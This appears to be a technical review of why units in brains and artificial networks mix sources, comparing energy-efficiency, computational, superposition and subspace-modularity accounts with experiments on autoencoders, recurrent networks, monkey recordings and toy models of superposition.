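The diagonal result is the most informative of the three. Removing both diagonals eliminates 17 of the 81 combinations, far more than a small corner cut, but only one point from each corner. The network seems more sensitive to corner cuts than the linear theory predicts, since the inequality would allow six missing points. This is possibly because ReLU units can also mix sources nonlinearly, and the linear theorem doesn't cover such codes.

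Two autoencoders showed the same pattern. The first, which had a nonlinear encoder and decoder, had to reproduce three sources, each with 21 possible values, from six nonnegative units. Removing data from the corners of the joint distribution caused far more mixing than removing central data or adding correlations that kept the full range.

The second autoencoder worked on 12,288 naturalistic images from the Isaac3D dataset, in which six known factors varied. It used quantised latent autoencoding, which restricts each of the 12 units to ten possible values and penalises large weights heavily. Corner cuts again mattered more than the other changes. This network has no explicit energy penalty on its activity, so the result supports the energy argument less strongly. But it suggests that other constraints that single out the units' axes can also make a network sensitive to corners.

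The last experiment used recurrent networks, whose activity at each step depends on the step before. A "teacher" network with two hidden units generated 10,000 sequences, and a "student" with 64 ReLU units learned to predict the teacher's outputs. The activities of the teacher's two hidden units were the sources. To control their joint distribution, Dorrell and colleagues first sampled the hidden states they wanted and then found inputs that would drive the teacher through them. They matched each new state to a nearby predicted one to keep the inputs small.

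The student stayed modular when the teacher's activities were correlated but still reached all the corners, and it became mixed-selective when the corners were missing. When the corners were sparser but still present, modularity also declined, but more slowly than when they were removed.

Across these experiments, correlation that leaves the corners intact is less harmful than cutting them, but it can still do some harm, which fits the shrinking energy advantage in the grid example. The networks are small, with two to six sources and at most a few dozen units in the layers that Dorrell and colleagues scored, so the experiments provide little evidence about networks that learn thousands of features.

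### Missing combinations in memory and movement tasks

*Don't Cut Corners* also applies the idea to two experiments on working memory in monkeys, which the published version omits. Xie and colleagues showed monkeys a sequence of dots, and the monkeys later looked at the dots' positions in order. Panichello and Buschman showed monkeys two coloured squares, and the monkeys later reported the colour of one. In both experiments, the prefrontal cortex held each item in its own set of directions of population activity. These sets were at right angles for the colours but overlapped for the dots.

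Dorrell and colleagues point out that Panichello and Buschman drew the two colours independently, so the same colour could appear twice, while Xie and colleagues never repeated a position within a sequence, which removed every combination with two equal items. Recurrent networks trained on each task reproduced the difference in results, and swapping the sampling schemes swapped the networks' results.

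The fit is only partial. About 20% of the colour-tuned neurons responded to both colours, whereas the theory predicts none, and the networks did not reproduce the exact angles for the dots. Running the dot task on monkeys with repeats allowed would be a direct test.

The same version of the work explains why some network models of reaching differ from monkeys. In networks trained to make one reach at a time, the activity that prepares a movement shares directions with the activity that drives it, whereas in monkeys the two are orthogonal. During a single reach, preparation and movement never overlap in time, so they are never both strong at once. When Dorrell and colleagues trained networks to prepare a second reach while making the first, the directions became nearly orthogonal. When the cue for the second reach arrived only after the first had ended, they became aligned again. Both versions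 had two reaches, so the number of reaches can't explain the difference.

### When one rare example decides the outcome

Under the theorem, a combination counts as fully present even if it occurs only once in a million examples. Dorrell and colleagues acknowledge that this surprising feature comes from assuming perfect reproduction. The network has to encode every example exactly, so one example can set a unit's bias for the whole dataset.

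They illustrate the problem with the four corners of a square, where each source is 0 or 1. The corner where both sources are 1 has a probability of 1%, and the others have 33% each. With all four corners in the data, a unit that adds the sources uses an energy of 0.70, about 3% more than the 0.68 that two separate units use. If the rare corner is missing, which removes only 1% of the data, a mixed unit can instead have an activity of 1 when both sources are 0, and of 0 otherwise. It then uses 0.33, about half the 0.67 that separate units use.

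Dorrell and colleagues then let the network make errors but penalized them. When the penalty was high, the network reproduced all four corners and its units were modular. When they lowered the penalty, the network made errors and its units became mixed. The sources were range independent in both cases, so the criterion fails when the penalty is low enough.

The penalty for misrepresenting an example is proportional to how often the example occurs, while the energy that mixing saves on all the other examples stays about the same. Below some frequency, the energy saved outweighs the penalty for getting the rare example wrong. That frequency is lower when errors are penalized more heavily. The illustration covers a single dataset and doesn't show where the threshold lies. *Convex Efficient Coding* addresses the question with a version of the theorem that penalizes squared errors instead of requiring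 exact reproduction.

In practice, a combination has to be common enough, or important enough to the task, for the network to learn it. Collecting more data does not necessarily help. If a combination has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a dataset of 1,000 examples has only about a 10% chance of including it, while a dataset of 100,000 almost certainly will. The theorem could therefore predict mixed units for the small dataset and modular units for the large one. But the combination would still make up only about 0.01% of the larger dataset, so a network trained to allow some error might not learn it.

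Conversely, the best code can be mixed even for independent sources if they have no fixed limits. If two sources follow identical bell curves, a finite sample forms a round cloud with empty corners. The ellipse is then close to a circle about as large as the cloud, and the uneven edge of the hull is likely to pass inside it somewhere, which would make a mixed code best for that sample. Whittington and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that every source has a limited range and reaches its extremes.

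## Mixed selectivity as an aid to computation

The computation account is the most widely held explanation of mixed selectivity. It starts from the fact that neurons in a brain often have to act on combinations of sources, whereas in the energy account a read-out only has to recover the sources themselves.

### The exclusive-or problem

Suppose that the rat and the reward can each be at the west end of the track (0) or the east end (1), and that a downstream neuron has to fire when they are at opposite ends. If p is the rat's position and r is the reward's, the neuron has to compute the exclusive or of p and r, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

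A linear read-out fires when the weighted sum w₁p + w₂r + c is above zero. When the rat and the reward are at opposite ends, the sum is either w₁ + c or w₂ + c, and these two values add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c. When they are at the same end, the sum is either c or w₁ + w₂ + c, and these add up to the same total. No choice of weights can make the read-out fire only for opposite ends, because the first two values would both have to be positive and the second two would not, which is impossible if the totals are equal. Linear mixed units don't help, because a weighted sum of their activities is still a weighted sum of p and r.

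Adding a unit whose activity is the product pr, so that it is active only when the rat and the reward are both in the east, solves the problem. The sum p + r − 2pr is 1 when they are at opposite ends and 0 otherwise. A single ReLU unit can supply the product, since max(0, p + r − 1) equals pr in all four situations.

Miller and Fusi (2013) give a version with pictures, in which A goes with A′ and B goes with B′. A read-out of neurons that encode the pictures separately cannot respond to both correct pairs and to neither of the wrong ones. Adding one neuron that distinguishes A′ from B′ only after A makes this possible. Mice faced a similar problem in the experiment with sample and test cues, where the reward was on the left or the right depending on whether the cues matched. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that neurons carrying this exclusive-or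 signal were spread across the posterior cortex. The mice needed activity in this network most when they had to combine the remembered cue with the current one.

### What high dimensionality buys

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, generalise the example using the dimensionality of a representation, which is the smallest number of coordinate axes needed to specify the activity patterns for all conditions. A condition is one combination of source values. They count the patterns' offset from zero as one more dimension, so the maximum dimensionality equals the number of conditions.

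If there are n sources with k values each, there are kⁿ conditions, but pure units can produce at most n(k − 1) + 1 dimensions. For example, four yes-or-no sources have 16 conditions, which pure units represent in only five dimensions. There are 65,536 ways to sort 16 conditions into two groups, and a linear read-out of the pure units can produce 1,882 of them, or about 3%. If nonlinear mixed units raise the dimensionality to 16, a linear read-out can produce all of them. A downstream neuron could then learn any yes-or-no decision about these conditions by changing only its own weights. The units have to mix the sources in different ways, because identical mixed units together add only one dimension.

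The main evidence that Fusi and colleagues cite comes from two monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. The first object was one of four, the second was one of the remaining three, and the memory test was either recognition or recall, which makes 24 conditions. Purely selective units could produce at most eight dimensions. In a population of 237 recorded prefrontal neurons and relabelled copies of them, the dimensionality came close to 24. The dimensionality fell when the monkeys made recall errors, although a decoder could still identify both objects from the neurons' activity. This drop came from the nonlinear part of the mixing. The monkeys apparently still had the information on those trials, but not in a form that downstream neurons could use.

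The fall in dimensionality was correlated with the errors but may not have caused them. Saving energy could also have contributed to the mixing, because the two objects in the experiment were always different, so the sources were not range independent.

High dimensionality is common beyond the prefrontal cortex. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 units recorded from 43 cortical regions during a complex task. Neurons fell into distinct functional types in only a few primary sensory areas. Shattering dimensionality, which measures how well a linear read-out can separate the task conditions into two arbitrary groups, was near its maximum in every region.

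Nonlinear mixing can also protect a code against noise. Suppose a pure code has one unit for each end where the rat can be and one for each end where the reward can be, so two units are always active, each at 1. Moving the rat changes two units by 1, which puts the old and new activity patterns √2 apart. A mixed code could instead give each of the four combinations its own unit, with an activity of √2. The energy (the sum of squared activities) is 2 in both codes, but any two patterns in the mixed code are 2 apart, so noise is less likely to turn one into another.

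*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* finds that mixed codes often produce orders of magnitude fewer decoding errors than pure codes with the same number of spikes. It also reports that neurons in monkey parietal cortex mixed two features the animals never had to combine. Flexible decision-making doesn't explain that mixing, but more reliable coding could.

### What it costs

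The main drawback of mixed selectivity is poorer generalisation. If every combination of variables has its own unit, a read-out that learns to respond when the rat is in the east and the reward is in the west learns nothing about how to respond when both are in the east. With a pure unit for the rat's position, what the read-out learned in the first case would also apply in the second. Noise makes the problem worse, because a read-out that learns from a few examples can respond to accidental variation along an irrelevant dimension as if it were a real difference. Fusi and colleagues therefore expect the brain to discard irrelevant dimensions as well as add useful ones, and they accept that specialised cells are best when a task depends on a single variable.

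The number of units is another limit. Thirty-seven yes-or-no sources have more possible combinations than the human brain has neurons, so the brain could not give each combination its own neuron.

Training can change the balance between these costs and benefits. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that activity was high-dimensional early in learning and became low-dimensional over several days. Single cells changed from random, nonlinear mixing to more minimal and structured selectivity, which helped the animals apply the rule to new stimuli. High dimensionality may therefore be most useful before an animal knows which combinations of variables matter.

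### When context splits units into groups

A task can require nonlinear mixing without determining how a network will arrange it. Johnston and Fusi (2024) examined this in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, the earlier version of their 2026 study, using tasks in which the correct rule depends on the context. For example, a shopper who wants to eat a banana today picks a ripe one, while one who wants it for tomorrow picks an unripe one. The right choice is an exclusive-or function of ripeness and context.

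The trained networks had 600 input units, one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units and a linear read-out. Each stimulus had seven binary features, three of which mattered for the decision, and one of two contexts was active. Each task applied one randomly chosen linear rule in the first context and another in the second.

Johnston and Fusi varied the number of tasks that a network had to perform on the same stimuli, from 1 to 20, and the form of the input. At one extreme, each variable had its own direction in the input, which made the input low-dimensional. At the other, every combination of all the variables had its own direction. Intermediate inputs blended the two.

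They looked for three kinds of solution in the hidden layer:

- In an explicitly modular network, separate groups of units are active in different contexts.
- In an implicitly modular network, the activity for each context has its own set of directions, but individual units take part in both.
- In an unstructured network, context has no special role, and units respond to many different combinations.

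Units in an explicit module are still mixed-selective, because their activity depends on both the context and the stimulus. The study therefore shows when a network organises its mixing around one source, the context, not when each source gets its own units.

With low-dimensional input, explicit modules formed whether the network had one task or ten. With high-dimensional input, the network was instead unstructured if it had few tasks and implicitly modular if it had many. Johnston and Fusi counted a network as explicitly modular if more than 5% of its hidden units were active in one context and nearly silent in the other, so not every unit in such a network had necessarily specialised.

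The number of tasks matters because a network can often solve a single task by splitting the stimuli by something other than context. For example, it could have separate units for large and small fruit if the rule is linear within each group. Each additional task rules out some of these alternatives, but splitting by context always works. In a simplified calculation with three relevant features, the expected number of alternatives is 3 × (2/3)ᵀ for T tasks, which is 2 for one task and about 0.05 for ten.

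When the input is high-dimensional, the network does not need to split into modules, because a linear read-out of the input could already solve the task. For blended inputs, Johnston and Fusi propose that the outcome depends on which component the network learns from faster. They tested this by training separate networks on each component. Explicit modularity began to decline at about the blend where learning from the high-dimensional component became faster. Adding irrelevant features slowed learning from that component, and modules then persisted with less structured inputs.

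Networks with low-dimensional input also generalised much better than those with high-dimensional input when Johnston and Fusi changed an irrelevant feature that had been constant during training. They were also faster to learn a new context that reused the rules of an old one.

The evidence that unstructured networks learn unrelated contexts faster is weaker. They did so when the input dimensionality was highest, but across the whole range of settings, lower-dimensional input tended to speed up learning for these contexts too.

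Shattering dimensionality within each context was high in all these networks, even though the tasks required no nonlinear combination of features within a context. Johnston and Fusi suggest that the high dimensionality came from either the input or the networks' random initial weights. A brain region can therefore be high-dimensional for reasons other than the demands of its task, which complicates the argument from brain recordings.

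### When modules help a network keep what it has learned

Modules might also protect old knowledge while a network learns something new, but this seems to depend on the scale of the network's initial weights. Small initial weights lead to "rich" learning, in which the hidden units change a lot and usually end up with a low-dimensional representation. Large initial weights lead to "lazy" learning, in which the hidden units stay close to their random starting point and the representation stays high-dimensional. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* reports that rich learning gave image networks structured representations of two tasks, which were orthogonal in the intermediate layers, while lazy learning produced representations that did not depend on the task in any hidden layer.

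In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) trained about 3,050 small recurrent networks on task A, then task B, and tested them on A again. In each task, the networks learned where six plants belonged on a dial in summer and in winter, with a fixed angle between each plant's two positions. The angle in task B was the same as in task A, slightly different or very different. Half the networks had a single group of 50 units, and the other half had two groups of 25, one for each task. The researchers scaled the initial weights by factors from 0.001 to 2.

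Both kinds of network learned both tasks. With large initial weights, they retained task A about equally well. With small initial weights, the single-group networks lost more of task A, especially when the angles were very different, while the two-group networks retained it. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) had reported the same pattern two months earlier.

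Much of the protection came from the design. The group for task A received no input during task B and was silent, so training could not change its weights. When both groups received all the input, the benefit was weaker. The more informative result is that single-group networks hardly needed modules when their activity was high-dimensional. This doesn't isolate dimensionality as the cause, because the scale of the initial weights also affects training. Korte and colleagues built the modules in, so the experiments show when modules are useful but don't test when a network will form them.

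### Where the two accounts disagree

The clearest test of the energy account is a nonlinear task with range-independent sources. The linear theorem favours modular units for such sources, but by the exclusive-or argument, a linear read-out of modular units can't solve the task. In Johnston and Fusi's networks, for example, hidden units combined stimulus and context even though every stimulus could occur in either context. Mixing can therefore arise when range independence holds.

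Defenders of the energy account can reply that the theorem covers only linear codes. Whittington and colleagues conjecture that each layer becomes as modular as its computation allows, so a nonlinear task would force some mixing, and the energy penalty on activity would limit that mixing to the combinations the task needs. The network trained to output "what" and "where" is consistent with this. Its task was nonlinear, but each output depended on only one source, and its units separated by source.

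The remaining disagreement is about mixing that the current task doesn't need. If mixing exists to provide flexibility, animals should have plenty of this extra mixing available for new tasks. The parietal recordings fit this prediction and the reliability argument equally well. The decline in mixing as monkeys learned a task fits the energy account better. Nonnegative activity also seems to matter in networks that perform demanding computations. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* reports that networks trained on many tasks reused the same patterns of activity across tasks, and that clusters of units carried these patterns when activity had to be positive.

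Mixed selectivity is hardest to explain as an aid to computation when the task is linear and its sources are not range independent. A network that only has to report each source separately gains nothing from nonlinear mixing, and linear mixing adds no dimensions. The energy account still predicts mixed units if enough of a corner is missing from the sources' joint range. Dorrell and colleagues found this in linear autoencoders, where mixed units appeared after they removed a single data point. Some mixing may also be only apparent, because a pure neuron can look mixed if it tracks a variable that nobody measured.

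Supporters of the computation account can answer that it is meant to explain nonlinear mixing, and that linear mixing is rare in real neurons. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, a review, describes linear mixing as only marginally present in recordings. But *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* reports neurons that mixed space and reward mostly linearly, so linear mixing is not always marginal, and the computation account does not explain it.

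## Superposition when sources outnumber units

Units may also mix sources simply because there are fewer units than sources. Unlike the computation account, this explanation applies to networks that only have to report each source. The energy theorems do not cover this case because they assume more units than sources. Part of the proof by Dorrell and colleagues replaces a mixed unit with one unit per source, which requires spare units.

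Exact reproduction also fails when sources outnumber units. Suppose d uncorrelated sources, each with a variance of 1, pass through m units, where m is smaller than d. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows that every linear read-out then has a total squared error of at least d − m. A modular code reaches that limit by carrying m sources perfectly and dropping the rest. A network with too few units may mix sources if that makes its errors smaller.

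### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in a small autoencoder. They call the sources features. The input x lists the values of n features, and the hidden layer has only m dimensions:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column wᵢ of W is the direction that represents feature i, and the model uses the same weights to encode and decode. Each feature is 0 with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

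For a single feature, the output is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ).

The first term is the signal, and the second is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with wᵢ. Without the ReLU, representing more than m features never lowers the loss. The ReLU sets negative interference on an absent feature to zero, so it adds nothing to the loss. A slightly negative b also removes small positive interference, though it shrinks real signals too. Most of the remaining error occurs when several features are active at once, which sparsity makes rare.

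How a network represents five features in two dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. When the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones directions at right angles and drops the others. At 80% sparsity, Elhage and colleagues found the four most important features in two antipodal pairs, with the directions in each pair exactly opposite. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon.

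Even with superposition, a network can be too narrow to represent every feature. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same model on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks represented some features strongly and others almost not at all, although all the features had the same statistics. Above a critical width, the network represented every feature. That width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active, which gives about 265 here, before a constant factor. Both above and below the critical width, networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

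### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. Following Shi and colleagues, suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. An antipodal code sets h = f₁ − f₂ and reads out ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The readout is exact when at most one feature is present. When both are present, they cancel, so both outputs are 0 and the squared error is 2. This happens with probability p², so the average squared error is 2p².

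Dropping one feature instead gives an average error of p. For p = 0.1, that error is 0.1, compared with 0.02 for the antipodal code, and the antipodal code is better whenever p is below one half. The ReLU is essential to this gain, because a linear read-out of the antipodal code explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

The features could also share a direction. With both weights equal to 1/√2, each output is (f₁ + f₂)/2, which is right if both features are present or both absent. If only one is present, each output is wrong by one half. Shi and colleagues cite a calculation by Tom McGrath, published alongside the toy model, in which the weights can align like this even for uncorrelated features, if they are frequent and important.

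The better arrangement depends on q, the probability that both features are present. The antipodal code has an error of 2q, and the shared direction has an error of p − q. The antipodal code is therefore better when q is below p/3, meaning that when one feature is present, the other is present less than a third of the time. The table gives the errors for p = 0.1 and a read-out with no constant term.

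| How often both features are present | Drop one | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1% (independent) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10% (always together) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

Overlap between two features' directions causes interference only when the features occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, account for this with a measure called effective interference. They multiply the overlap of the two directions by how often both features are active and by the average product of their activities when both are active. The measure is zero for features that never occur together, even if their directions are exactly opposite.

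### Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer

Nothing so far concerns individual units, because rotating the toy model's hidden layer does not change its output. Mixed units also differ from superposition because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a rotation can mix the units while the features' directions stay at right angles and do not interfere.

Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, giving h = ReLU(Wx), to make the units' axes meaningful. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five units and examined the one with the lowest loss. At low sparsity, units tended to represent one feature each. As sparsity rose, more units became mixed, and some networks contained both kinds.

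Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this model. The hidden ReLU only hinders copying the input, so if the network has hidden biases, training makes them large enough to keep every unit in its linear range. The model has no energy penalty, which would discourage such biases.

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes networks trained to compute the absolute value of each feature, a task that needs the ReLU. A network can do this exactly with two units per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 100 features and 40 units, each unit represented a single feature when the features were dense. When the features were sparse, units represented several features, although those for the most important features tended to represent only one. Many mixed units had one large weight and several small ones, so a researcher who examined only their strongest responses would think they represented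 a single feature.

Mixed units do not prove that units are scarce. Shi and colleagues describe networks with at least as many units as features, in which random initial weights happen to favour the same unit for several features and a sparsity penalty or noise then preserves this arrangement. Retraining with more units would help to distinguish the possible causes of mixing. Mixing caused by scarcity should fade as the layer widens, but mixing that saves energy should remain, because the energy theorem already assumes spare units.

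### When interference helps

Elhage and colleagues mostly studied independent features, but they also tried correlated ones. Their networks placed correlated features at right angles if there was room, and otherwise close together. With even less room, the networks merged the features into one direction that carried their sum. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that overlap between correlated features matters much more in realistic data, where many features are correlated at once.

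The last row of the table shows why. If two features always have the same value f and both have a weight of 1/√2, the signal for each is f/2. The interference adds the other f/2, so the total is exactly f.

The same can happen with any number of features. The covariance matrix of the features can be broken down into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation, each with its own variance. The rank of the matrix is the number of components whose variance is not zero. If the rank is at most m, a linear autoencoder can keep all of these components and reproduce the data perfectly. With each feature measured from its mean, the interference on feature i is then

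(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ,

which is always proportional to the feature itself. Suppose that twelve features vary together in only two dimensions and their directions are evenly spaced around a circle. Each ‖wᵢ‖² is 2/12, so a feature supplies one sixth of its own reconstruction and the other eleven supply the rest. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, because a linear read-out is enough to recover the features.

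Weight decay favours the low-rank solution. If a network filters out interference as noise with a ReLU, each represented feature needs a squared weight norm of about 1 to preserve its signal, so the total for d features is about d. In the low-rank solution, WᵀW is a projection onto m dimensions, so the squared norms add up to exactly m. For the circle of twelve features, the total is 2 instead of 12.

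Real data are only approximately low-rank, so interference does not match the signal perfectly. The leftover variation can make absent features look present, but a ReLU and a negative bias can suppress these false positives. A network can therefore both use and filter interference, even for the same feature. Prieto and colleagues do not have a full theory of when each mechanism dominates.

### Twelve months and 10,000 words

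Their first experiment used twelve binary features, one for each month. For each example, they picked a point on the yearly cycle and made months near that point more likely to be present. They then trained autoencoders with various numbers of hidden dimensions, with and without a ReLU on the output.

The linear networks always learned the main principal components, which arranged the months in a circle. The ReLU networks learned the same circle when they had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, they used antipodal pairs. With twelve, each month had its own direction and the circle disappeared. The data had the same correlations throughout, so the number of dimensions determined whether those correlations shaped the code.

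For their second experiment, which used real text, Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common words such as prepositions. Each example recorded only which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. There were 1,621,198 training examples and 180,133 validation examples. The advantage over studying a language model is that the features are known in advance.

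With 200 hidden dimensions, words with related meanings clustered together. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but came back when training included weight decay, as expected from the argument about weight norms. The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. A linear read-out explained 98% of their variance, although no two months had vectors at right angles.

Words connected with the Beatles show how much a feature can depend on interference. The network explained more than half the variance of "Beatles" in ordinary text but hardly reproduced the word when it was the only input. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation examples that contained "Beatles". The network therefore reproduces such a word poorly in an unfamiliar context.

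Prieto and colleagues found both kinds of superposition in a single network with 800 dimensions. A linear read-out could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. They set the threshold for recovery at half the variance explained, and the exact split depends on this threshold. They found similar clusters, and a circle for the days of the week, in a second collection of web text.

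A circle or a map can form inside a network without correlated features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using data in which every pair of cities occurred equally often. The network still learned a map, because coordinates are useful for the task. Keeping only the directions in its representation that carried the coordinates lowered its accuracy only from 98% to 93%, whereas removing those directions lowered it to 22%.

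### Corners and covariance

The energy account and the account by Prieto and colleagues both link mixing to dependence between sources. In the energy account, mixing depends mainly on which extreme combinations occur at all, whereas Prieto and colleagues relate it to the spectrum of the covariance matrix, meaning how the variance is divided among the principal components. The spectrum depends on how often combinations occur and can stay the same when an extreme combination disappears.

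The accounts lead to different predictions in two of the earlier examples. In the first, the rat and the reward are at the same end of the track 90% of the time, and all four combinations occur. If the ends are coded as −1 and 1, the component for the sum of the two sources has a variance of 1.8, and the component for their difference has a variance of 0.2. The energy theorem predicts separate units, but a linear network with only one unit would preserve the most variance, 90%, by carrying the sum.

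Weight decay can have the same effect even when there are enough units. If a linear autoencoder with shared encoding and decoding weights minimizes squared error plus γ times the sum of its squared weights, it discards every component with variance below γ/2. In this example, any γ between 0.4 and 3.6 removes the difference and keeps the sum. The difference is nonzero only when the rat and the reward are at opposite ends, so discarding it means ignoring the two rare corners. This resembles what happened when Dorrell and colleagues allowed errors in the energy model. The two accounts can therefore agree on such data once the network no longer has to reproduce every example exactly.

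The second example, a sharper test, consists of the four situations in which either the rat or the reward is at an end and the other is in the middle. All the corners are missing, so the energy theorem predicts mixed units. But the sources are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so the spectrum is flat and does not favor overlap between their directions. An experiment on such data would need spare units and have to measure both unit selectivity and the angles between directions.

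Existing evidence on missing combinations in text comes from word vectors. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue that the vectors for months form a circle because how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, such as those among musical chords. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that contained two months, the circle survived at moderate numbers of dimensions. They attribute this to an underlying variable that controls the co-occurrence statistics, which here could be the time of year, since it also affects words such as "Christmas". Removing the combinations of months therefore left the wider pattern of correlations in place. This favours the covariance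 account of how directions are arranged, but it leaves open what individual units would do, because the axes of word vectors have no special meaning.

The support of the features, meaning the combinations of values they can take, can still matter when features outnumber dimensions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) analyses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into a larger set of features. Two strongly correlated features can remain separate in the best solution if they are sometimes both absent. If at least one is always present, separate features with very similar directions are unstable, and the autoencoder tends to merge them. To keep features separate, it is sufficient that when any one is absent, the others still cover their full range. This condition is a variant of range independence. These results apply to the features the autoencoder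 extracts, which may differ from those the network uses.

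## Modules in subspaces instead of single units

The energy, computation and scarcity accounts are all proposed explanations for why single units mix sources. Under the subspace account, researchers instead look for functions in different directions of population activity. Most of the evidence for this account comes from deleting those directions and measuring which functions fail.

### Three levels of modularity

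The deletion test that Saha and colleagues use comes from neuroscience, where a double dissociation, in which each function can fail while the other survives, is the best evidence that two functions are separate. To apply it to artificial networks, they first re-express the activity with a matrix Q. If h lists the activities of the units, then z = Qh is the new description. They divide z into a block for function A, a block for function B and a residual block for everything else. How freely Q can vary defines three levels of modularity:

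- At the unit level, Q can only reorder the units, so each function needs its own set of units.
- At the orthogonal level, Q can rotate the activity, so each function needs its own directions, and these must be at right angles to the other function's.
- At the linear level, Q can be any invertible matrix that does not stretch some directions too much more than others. The directions for the two functions no longer have to be at right angles.

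A function here is a whole task or skill, so a unit that serves only one function can still depend on several sources.

The earlier rotated code, with units u = (p + r)/√2 and v = (p − r)/√2 for the rat's position p and the reward's location r, is modular at the orthogonal level but not at the unit level. Switching off u damages both read-outs, changing position to (p − r)/2 and reward location to (r − p)/2. After a 45-degree rotation, p and r have separate coordinates, and deleting one leaves the other intact.

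Now suppose that the activities are h₁ = p + 0.6r and h₂ = 0.8r. The directions for p and r are about 53 degrees apart, so no rotation can separate them. A general linear map can, because h₁ − 0.75h₂ equals p and 1.25h₂ equals r.

### Deleting subspaces in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 11 cognitive tasks at once. Some networks used softplus units, whose activity is always positive, and others used tanh units, whose activity ranges from −1 to 1. Both kinds reached more than 95% accuracy on every task.

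The main comparison was between two tasks that share no computation. In the Anti task, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the DM1 task, it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. The researchers trained Q together with two linear read-outs so that one block of z was sufficient for Anti and another for DM1. They then ran the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, and converted the result back into unit activities.

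They scored each result with a double dissociation index. It is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if that difference is negative. The index approaches 1 if each deletion destroys accuracy on its own task without reducing accuracy on the other.

| Network and functions | Units | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, Anti and DM1 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
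| Tanh, Anti and DM1 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

In the softplus network, deleting units was already fairly selective. In the tanh network, deleting the most specialised units did so much damage elsewhere that the index was zero. A search for a better set of units raised the index only to 0.08, whereas rotation revealed a separation that no set of units had shown.

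Every rotation is a linear map, so the best general linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation. The slight fall from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus network therefore shows that training did not find the best map. Training optimised how well each block could perform its own task, which is not quite what the index measures.

The last row comes from a different task, in which ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal determined which one to report. Intact networks were right 87% of the time. Deleting the motion subspace cut accuracy on motion to 51%, about the 50% expected from guessing, but accuracy on colour only to 84%. Deleting the colour subspace cut accuracy on colour to 56% and on motion to 85%. Because guessing sets a floor on accuracy, the index could not have been much above 0.37, so 0.28 is a strong result. This result required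 directions that were not at right angles.

### Why positive activity favours unit clusters

In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained single networks on 20 tasks. They found that the recurrent units formed clusters serving different tasks in softplus networks but not in tanh networks. Saha and colleagues reproduced this contrast. For 74% of units in their softplus networks, activity varied more than three times as much in one of the two tasks as in the other, compared with 30% of units in their tanh networks.

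*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, by Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo, helps identify the cause. They trained networks on 15 tasks with 48 combinations of settings. One activation function was a rectified tanh, which levels off at 1 like an ordinary tanh but replaces negative values with zero. Networks with this function or softplus had units that were active in only a few kinds of computation, whereas ordinary tanh networks did not. Whether activity can be negative therefore seems to matter more than whether it levels off.

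*Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* found a similar grouping in the paths that population activity follows. ReLU and sigmoid networks resembled each other and differed from tanh networks. Sigmoid units level off, as tanh units do, but never become negative.

Driscoll and colleagues explain the clusters much as Whittington and colleagues explain separate units for categories. Computations that could interfere with each other need activity patterns at right angles, so they cannot share nonnegative units. They can share tanh units, because the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles even though both units are active in each. The tasks are comparable to categories because these networks never perform two tasks in the same trial.

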